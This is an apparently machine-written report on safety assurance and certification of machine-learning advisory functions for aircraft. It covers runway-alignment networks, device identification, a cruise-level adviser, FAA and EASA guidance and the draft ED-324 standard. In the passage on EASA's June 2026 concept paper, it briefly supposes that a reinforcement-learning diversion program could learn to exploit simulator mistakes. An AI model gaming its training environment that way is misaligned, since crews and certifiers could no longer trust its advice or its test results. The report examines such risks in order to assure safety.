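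Any network makes some errors on new images. Even if its developers consider such an error normal, Paul and colleagues count it as a failure condition if it can contribute to a higher-level failure. The rule makes sense for advisory functions too, because a model that meets its accuracy requirement can still lead a crew to the wrong airport.

### Training images and night errors

The data came from a public Stanford University collection. Its creators used a flight simulator to take pictures from the right wing of a Cessna 208B on one runway, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. They reduced each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 brightness values to keep the network simple. Paul and colleagues chose a network trained on 179,327 images from all four conditions. The test set had 26,396 images.

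| Test images | Mean squared error, both outputs combined |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The error at night is about four to six times the error in the other conditions. Networks trained without night images did much worse at night, with errors of 69 to 103. Even a network trained only on night images had an error of 21.6, so adding daytime images reduced the error at night.

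These figures do not show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. They combine errors in distance and angle, and they are averages, so they could be acceptable even if a few errors were very large. The example requirement is for the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. It sets no error limit and omits the distance from the centreline, so testers could not use it to decide whether 15.7 is good enough.

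### GE's three arguments

The argument for Intent depends on the requirements being correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must also suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, because a network learns its detailed behaviour from data. The Stanford images could at best support this for one simulated runway in four kinds of light. They come from only one of the three camera positions, so they provide no evidence for the nose and left-wing networks.

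To show Correctness, engineers check the network against its requirements once after training and again on the aircraft computer or a suitable substitute. They need separate data for development and for these checks so that developers cannot tune the network to the final test. Paul and colleagues also assume that every image is prepared the same way in development, testing and flight. If the aircraft's software cropped the images differently, the test results might no longer apply.

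Innocuity was the hardest to argue, because nobody can point to the parts of a neural network that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues therefore argue indirectly:

1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component.
2. A requirement, either on the component or on the system that receives its output, mitigates each one.
3. If some part of the component could still cause unacceptable harm, there would be a failure condition that the first two steps had missed, which contradicts them.

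The logic is valid, but the first step assumes most of what the engineers need to prove. Paul and colleagues say their own list of failure conditions is only representative, and that such a list is hard to prove complete for a non-deterministic system in the real world. An engineer who had not thought of traffic at the alternate airports could complete all three steps for the diversion program without noticing the gap.

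The second step relies on the flight management system to catch errors that a network cannot detect in itself. In the example requirement, the system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At ten cycles a second, that takes one second, during which an aircraft moving at 60 knots would roll about 31 metres. The rule would not catch two networks that agree on a wrong answer, and an announcement alone does not help an aircraft that nobody is supervising.

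Darkness affects all three cameras at once, so the networks may well make the same error. Suppose each network is badly wrong on 1 landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, at least two networks are wrong together on about 3 landings in a million. If 10% of the errors have a cause that affects all three, the figure rises to at least 100 in a million. Using three networks therefore does little to justify DAL A until engineers measure how often the networks fail together.

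Paul and colleagues present general arguments for others to adapt, but do not supply the evidence needed to complete them for the runway system. They also leave several questions open, including how to define an unusual image for the filter, how to test whether a data set is representative, how to estimate a network's probability of failure, and how to detect its failures in operation. An applicant would need to answer most of these before claiming that the system is safe enough for DAL A.

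### From level D to level A

GE's earlier case was much less demanding. Its networks monitored a battery that keeps the flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft's power fails. The failure condition was minor, so the function needed only DAL D. At that level, the engineers did not require checking the training samples for malicious or incorrect data. They likened training data to low-level software requirements, which conventional DAL D projects usually do not have to review.

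In the battery case, requirements on the network component alone had to mitigate every failure condition. This was not enough in the runway case, because a network that gives a wrong output for an ordinary-looking image has no other information with which to detect the error. Paul and colleagues therefore added the three cameras and allowed requirements on the receiving system to mitigate failure conditions too.

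They think the battery case showed that their approach is viable. Daw and Holloway report a more mixed result. According to them, the engineers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data was representative. In GE's argument, requirements make the failure conditions harmless only if the finished component meets them, which is what Correctness means. Without fully demonstrating Correctness, the engineers had shown only that the component would be harmless if it worked as specified.

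### ADIMA and its defeaters

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied both EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a system they built to identify which device is connected to an aircraft computer from the device's electrical behaviour. They tested it with coloured LED lights and considered two uses, cabin lighting at DAL D and emergency lighting at DAL A.

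ADIMA contains two neural networks. An autoencoder compresses each measurement and reconstructs it, and a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar device. If the difference is small, a classifier identifies the device's colour. The initial data contained 1,600 measurements from LEDs in four colours, with 20 LEDs per colour and 20 measurements per LED.

The classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data, but it labelled every motor and every empty socket as an LED, usually with 100% confidence. The autoencoder flagged these as unfamiliar, so the complete system could reject them. However, the test data also included a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The autoencoder accepted it, and the classifier got the colour wrong.

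Luettig and colleagues did not fully cover 13 of EASA's objectives. Seven of these do not apply at DAL D, and others concerned formal plans and procedures that were outside the project. One of the hardest objectives was confirming that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, because they knew of no reliable way to decide how much data is enough. They also could not fully meet the requirement for independence at the higher levels, although three people collected different parts of the data.

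Luettig and colleagues judged the objectives for human factors, explanation and ethics not applicable, because ADIMA has no contact with the crew. They therefore did not apply the objectives that matter most for a cockpit adviser. They think, though, that EASA's guidance suits systems that directly support a pilot better than it suits theirs.

The objectives mostly led them to check whether they had done a piece of work. When they wrote an argument for the Overarching Properties, they had to explain why the work was sufficient, and in doing so they found several defeaters. The right-hand column applies these defeaters to the diversion program.

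| What nobody could show for ADIMA | The same problem in the diversion program |
|---|---|
| That the ODD is complete and the data represents it | The ODD may leave out traffic at other airports |
| Which model settings and analyses reviewers need to check | Reviewers may not know whether the size of the network affects rare cases |
| That the developers have thought of every device outside the ODD | The developers may not have thought of every unusual emergency |
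| That there is enough test data | A random sample supports an error rate but may miss rare combinations |
| That they have found every source of unintended behaviour | The model may have learned a preference that no test reveals |

The green LED is a real example of the third defeater, since nobody had planned for a device that looked familiar but was not. These defeaters identify steps that an authority would have to accept on engineering judgement, but none of them proves that ADIMA is unsafe.

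Developers cannot simply reuse ADIMA's argument for another system. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three aviation systems and found that the argument strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway identify the systems as a vision system for landing, a collision avoidance network and an engine monitor. The collision avoidance network copies a validated table, so its argument could draw on formal proof and a safety net. The diversion program has no such table and would therefore need a different argument.

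### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety argument usually want the system to be approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They missed the danger that the safety case should have revealed.

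One remedy is independent review. Reviewers could write their own list of ways the diversion program might send an aircraft to an unsafe airport before they read the safety argument. Reviewers who see only the finished argument may follow its reasoning, much as pilots in the Hanover scenario started from the recommended airport and looked for objections. If the reviewers' list includes "many other aircraft are going there" and the argument doesn't mention it, they have found a defeater.

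Daw and Holloway want engineers to write the first arguments for a new technology by hand, because this helps applicants and authorities find gaps. They warn against automating the work before anyone knows what a sufficient argument looks like. GE's engineers have put their requirements and hazards into a format from which software could assemble an assurance case once the evidence exists. Such software could detect a requirement with no test, but not a hazard that nobody had entered.

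### Measuring confidence in an argument

Most safety arguments also don't include a probability that the main claim is true. The obvious way to calculate one is to estimate confidence in each sub-claim and combine the results. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims for the diversion program. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The 95% figures are also judgements, unless they come from a statistical test.

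In 2017, NASA's Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for this kind of calculation and showed that the methods can give implausible results. A precise total may also discourage reviewers from questioning the judgements behind it.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposes a narrower use of numbers. While the system is running, the method calculates how confident engineers can be that a specified property holds. It worked when applied to an aviation system with a learned component. For the diversion program, the property might be that the aircraft will land with its fuel reserve intact. The result can update one part of the argument during the flight, but it depends on a probabilistic model that needs its own assurance. The method also covers only the properties engineers have specified, so a hazard they had overlooked would not lower the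 calculated confidence.

Authorities could at least measure how well reviewers find defeaters, just as testers measure how well pilots catch bad advice. Suppose someone plants ten flaws in a copy of the argument, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real flaws, so there are about 15 in total and about six remain. This estimate would be too low if the real flaws were harder to find, which is likely if the reviewers share the authors' blind spots.

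## What aviation authorities accept for advisory functions

Neither the FAA nor EASA has adopted detailed rules for machine learning on aircraft, but the FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to approve a small advisory function that uses it.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

An airliner's most economical altitude changes as the aircraft burns fuel and becomes lighter. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function suggests a suitable altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

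Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the company. The function is DAL D, the level for minor failure conditions. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, said at a panel that the network offered pilots no new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company wanted to test the certification path and worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

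Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the training data, how engineers collected and selected it, and how they trained the network
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and the applicant then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA and applicants use issue papers to settle certification questions that existing guidance does not answer. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

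The FAA has approved the issue paper, which establishes how Collins can show compliance. Equipment that contains the network needs its own approval. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans mentions such an approval or any airline that uses the network.

### Why the agreement does not extend to harder advice

Bezzecchi and colleagues justify level D by pointing out that RCL only makes recommendations and that the pilot is always in the loop. That reason is weak by itself, because TCAS also only makes recommendations and its software must meet level B. A better reason is that a poor cruising altitude usually wastes fuel and does little other harm. In the earlier hazard calculation, some altitude suggestions led into severe icing, which was a major failure condition. An adviser that could make such suggestions would belong at level C.

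Collins could also compare the network with the original algorithm, whereas captains would have to judge the diversion program's answers.

Level D also avoids some of the hardest problems with neural networks. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at that level, so Collins did not need a substitute for it. The company also did not have to trace each line of code to a low-level requirement. An applicant at level C or above has to deal with both problems, and the RCL agreement provides no precedent for doing so.

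### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The regulations don't specify a technology, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for frozen models, which it calls "learned AI".

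The FAA acknowledges that the detailed guidance is inadequate, partly because engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements. Failure analysis also requires engineers to list the ways a network could go wrong, which may be impossible. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

The FAA has not written one guideline for all learned systems because it doubts that a single type of evidence would suit them all. Companies propose methods for particular projects, and the FAA tailors an issue paper to each project. A company that retrains its model with data collected in service must show that the new version is safe before installing it. The FAA treats models that keep learning in flight as a research topic and says they may need new regulations.

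The roadmap also recommends gaining experience on aircraft whose accidents would do less harm, such as experimental aircraft and small drones. On a small drone, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause a loss of control. A program that ranks landing sites might therefore need level B on an airliner but only level D on the drone. The drone's developers would learn how to collect evidence, but their test results would not cover an airliner's airports, weather or crew.

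The FAA treats problems between pilots and automation as human-factors issues, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. For example, a pilot's tendency to accept the first airport on an advisory list would come under existing human-factors guidance, whatever software produced the list.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic, then show that the installed system meets them. The right-hand column shows how each characteristic applies to the diversion program.

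| Characteristic | What it covers | The diversion program |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | How often the first choice matches the captain's recorded choice |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The list it gives in a 30-knot wind, and in a 45-knot wind when the ODD stops at 40 |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in the model's predictions | The share of new diversions in which an unacceptable airport comes first |
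| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that this share is below 1 in 100 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Whether one more knot of wind changes the first choice |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Whether the records include enough winter nights |

These suit RCL well because the original algorithm gives an expected output for every input. High precision in the diversion program would only mean that it often agrees with captains. Its developers would have to define expected error in terms of unacceptable airports, as in the table, and justify that definition to the FAA.

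The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is also narrower than the usual one in software engineering. The three-neuron network gave its highest score to an airport with too short a runway. If the ODD included that runway length and flying time, the FAA's definition would count that score as intended behaviour. An applicant would have to catch the score as an error, and an average over thousands of cases might not reveal it.

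FAA-funded research has gone well beyond level D. For example, a July 2026 report by Paul and colleagues covers a runway-alignment system at level A, but its general arguments are not FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the FAA published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems. The underlying research ended in September 2024, so it does not reflect the latest projects.

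### EASA's learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA began with general guidance and intends to apply it to individual products. The guidance centres on learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to models that learn from data. Developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the model performs as required, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

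Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the other as they test the code, the system and the aircraft. A learned model adds another V, which makes a W. For the diversion program, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers write requirements and an ODD for the learned part, such as a limit of 1 unacceptable first choice in 100.
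2. They collect and label past diversions, check them against written quality requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of network, train it, and record the data and settings behind each version.
4. They test the trained model on independent data, check how it responds to small changes in the inputs, and calculate a limit on how much worse it could perform on new ones.
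5. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the installed model against the requirements from the first step, then test the complete system and the aircraft.

Training is at the bottom of the W's first V, and the software on the aircraft's computer is at the bottom of the second. At the middle of the W, the trained model has passed its tests but is not yet ready to fly. If engineers later change the aircraft's computer, they have to work out which steps to repeat.

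The FAA also conducted a joint research project with Daedalean, partly to assess the W-shaped process and inform the agency's future policy. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes a neural network that guides light aircraft to a runway as a backup for satellite navigation. In flight tests, the system identified runways, including some it had not been trained on.

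Step 4 is difficult because it requires a limit on generalisation error, and the MLEAP project found no conclusive method for establishing one for deep networks.

EASA also requires explanations that give developers and certifiers enough technical detail to trace the model's behaviour, and that let pilots understand its recommendations during the flight. If nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures. Giving pilots explanations could make errors harder to catch, since explanations led pilots to check less in the NASA trial described earlier.

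According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and will not accept learned components at level A or B. EASA also will not lower a component's level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

In practice, EASA also decides early cases individually, using special conditions and certification review items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA gave Asia-Pacific authorities a list of its recent AI work. The list included publications and research but no approvals.

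### The proposed rules of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposed rules respond to the EU's AI Act, which requires EASA to align aviation rules with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

EASA's proposal applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), so it includes cockpit advisers. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers both supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* points out that EASA wrote requirements that do not depend on a particular technology instead of adapting existing regulations.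 The FAA has chosen to adapt its existing regulations.

The proposal is only a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft certification. Until then, a company that wants to certify a diversion program can use the framework to predict what EASA will ask for, but cannot rely on it as a settled rule.

Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, and that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal.

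### The draft concept paper of June 2026

EASA uses concept papers to tell applicants what to expect while it works on rules and industry works on standards. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue, the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation), in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

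Both added techniques could produce a diversion program. With reinforcement learning, a program could learn from the outcomes of thousands of simulated diversions instead of copying captains. It would not pick up captains' preference for airports with a maintenance base, but it could learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and facts, such as "with a fire on board, prefer an airport with rescue services". Engineers can trace each rule to a reason, but may struggle to predict how hundreds of rules will interact.

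The addition of Level 3 extends the guidance to cases where no person receives the advice, such as a drone whose planner might choose from a learned ranking with nobody watching.

The consultation ended on 12 August 2026. EASA's web page for it still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3", so applicants do not yet have a final version.

### ED-324 and its limit at level C

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard that both authorities could accept, as they accept DO-178C for software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

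The standard treats one or more models, together with the code that prepares their inputs and outputs, as a single "machine learning constituent". In the diversion program, this would include the network, the code that scales the fuel and wind figures for it, and the code that turns its scores into a list. A mistake in scaling the wind can make the advice wrong even if the network is perfect, so it makes sense to verify the code and the network together. The standard adds a layer between the existing ones. ARP4754B still applies to the system above, and DO-178C to the software below.

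SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the limits of the standard's first issue. That issue covers ground and airborne equipment, with or without a crew on board, but only frozen models that learned from labelled examples. Applicants cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B, for which the committee has not agreed on guidance.

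The table shows how this limit applies to functions from earlier sections, assuming each one uses a frozen model trained on labelled examples.

| Function | Worst failure condition | Level | Within the first issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | Minor | D | Yes |
| Terrain warning | Major | C | Yes |
| Diversion program, if bad lists are hazardous | Hazardous | B | No |
| Runway alignment | Catastrophic | A | No |

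The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. This is a large omission for an adviser, because a company could meet every objective in the standard without finding out how often pilots reject bad advice. A separate committee report on human factors is in preparation. An adviser built on a language model would probably fall outside the standard, because developers usually train such models with other methods besides labelled examples.

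The committee missed its original target of 2022. In August 2025 it was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Reports on example applications and on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to work without official examples.

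The delay is a particular problem for EASA, which wants the standard to support its rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, covers the whole process, and reflects experience from a wide range of projects.

### The FAA's objection to ED-324

The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how well the finished model works. A team could document its data carefully, follow every step and still produce a network that ranks an airport with a short runway first. The FAA intends its six characteristics to measure the model that will be used in flight.

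SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, with system-level requirements that set the performance a model must reach. They also say that an installed model, like any other software, is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This rule is hard to apply to a model whose developers expect it to be wrong in a known share of cases. Presumably, "correct" means that the model's error rate is within the agreed limit.

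Whether test results for the finished model can be trusted also depends on the development process. If a team tried 20 models on the same 299 test cases and reported only the best result, only the development records would reveal it. An authority therefore needs evidence about both the process and the finished model. For soft advice, the finished model deserves more attention than it gets under DO-178C, because no one can review a network's weights the way they review code.

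If the authorities do not agree on a standard, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same advisory function. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep useful functions off aircraft. They recommend joint FAA and EASA pilot projects, and wider use of the existing agreement under which each authority can accept the other's findings.

### Tablets and tools on the ground

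Developers can avoid much of this scrutiny by putting an adviser on a tablet. Airline crews already use tablets, known as electronic flight bags, for charts and performance calculations. Under advisory circular 120-76, the FAA authorises an airline to use such applications without approving their design, so developers do not have to follow DO-178C. An application qualifies only if its failure would have no more than a minor effect.

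A table of nearby airports with their weather would probably qualify, but a ranking of those airports would not if a bad ranking could be hazardous. The two may look similar on screen, since a software update could add a "recommended" label to a table that crews already use. But the Hanover trial suggests that recommendations on a tablet can sway pilots, so an airline should treat such a label as a new function and reassess its failure conditions.

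Another option is to give the advice to staff on the ground. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A dispatcher might use a learned program to suggest and rank alternate airports before departure, then check each one against the weather, the runway data and the fuel plan. The dispatcher can use these checks to confirm that an airport is usable, but would have to redo the program's work to confirm that it is the best choice. If the airline relies on the ranking without verifying it, EASA expects the tool to meet a standard that matches the risk.

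### Military aircraft

Military authorities approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil regulator would not, but they face the same technical difficulties. The US Department of Defense (2025) advises its test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its guidebook offers technical guidance and does not set a standard for approval.

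NATO's STANAG 4671, an airworthiness standard for large fixed-wing military drones, does not cover non-deterministic flight, which it defines as flight that nobody has planned or that the drone's crew cannot predict. The standard does not ban such flight, but a country that wants to fly a drone this way has to set its own requirements.

An advisory function can make random suggestions without making a flight non-deterministic in this sense. If a program suggests a different airport on each run, but a remote operator chooses one and approves the route, the crew still know where the drone will go. If an automatic planner acts on the suggestions instead, the crew may not be able to predict the route. The standard's definition therefore depends on who or what acts on the advice, as well as on the software. A frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input could also fall under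 the exclusion if the crew cannot tell what the drone will do.

### Whether to start with low-criticality advice

Both authorities want companies to begin with functions that can do little harm, so that engineers and regulators can learn from a real product. The FAA also argues that heavy requirements at low levels would discourage the projects that provide this experience. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist who chaired the panel that Evans describes, said the FAA wants industry to help teach the regulator.

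RCL supports this argument. It gave Collins and the FAA an agreed set of evidence for a neural network, which neither had before. If the network entered service on a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year and receiving one suggestion an hour, it would also produce 3 million suggestions a year. Collins could check every suggestion by running the original algorithm on the recorded inputs. If none were unacceptable, it could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate in those conditions was below about 1 in a million.

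The diversion program would gain much less from the same fleet, because the fleet would have only about 30 engine failures a year. Experience with an easy function doesn't make up for too little data on a hard one.

Low-criticality projects also tend to avoid the functions for which machine learning is most useful. Collins could already calculate a cruising altitude without a neural network, and having that reference algorithm made RCL manageable. Soft advice and object recognition have no such algorithm. Methods that work at level D may also be insufficient at more critical levels, as GE's engineers found when they moved from a battery monitor to runway alignment.

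Another objection is that the policy gives companies a reason to classify advice as harmless. A manufacturer that assumes pilots will catch errors can claim level D and avoid the stricter requirements. Some applicants have similarly underestimated the severity of losing TCAS.

These objections suggest choosing early projects for what developers can learn from them, but they do not justify starting with hazardous functions, where mistakes could kill people. For a level D adviser without a reference algorithm, such as one that ranks parking stands or suggests when to begin a descent for passenger comfort, developers would have to define acceptable answers and measure how often pilots follow bad ones. The diversion program needs both steps, neither of which RCL required.
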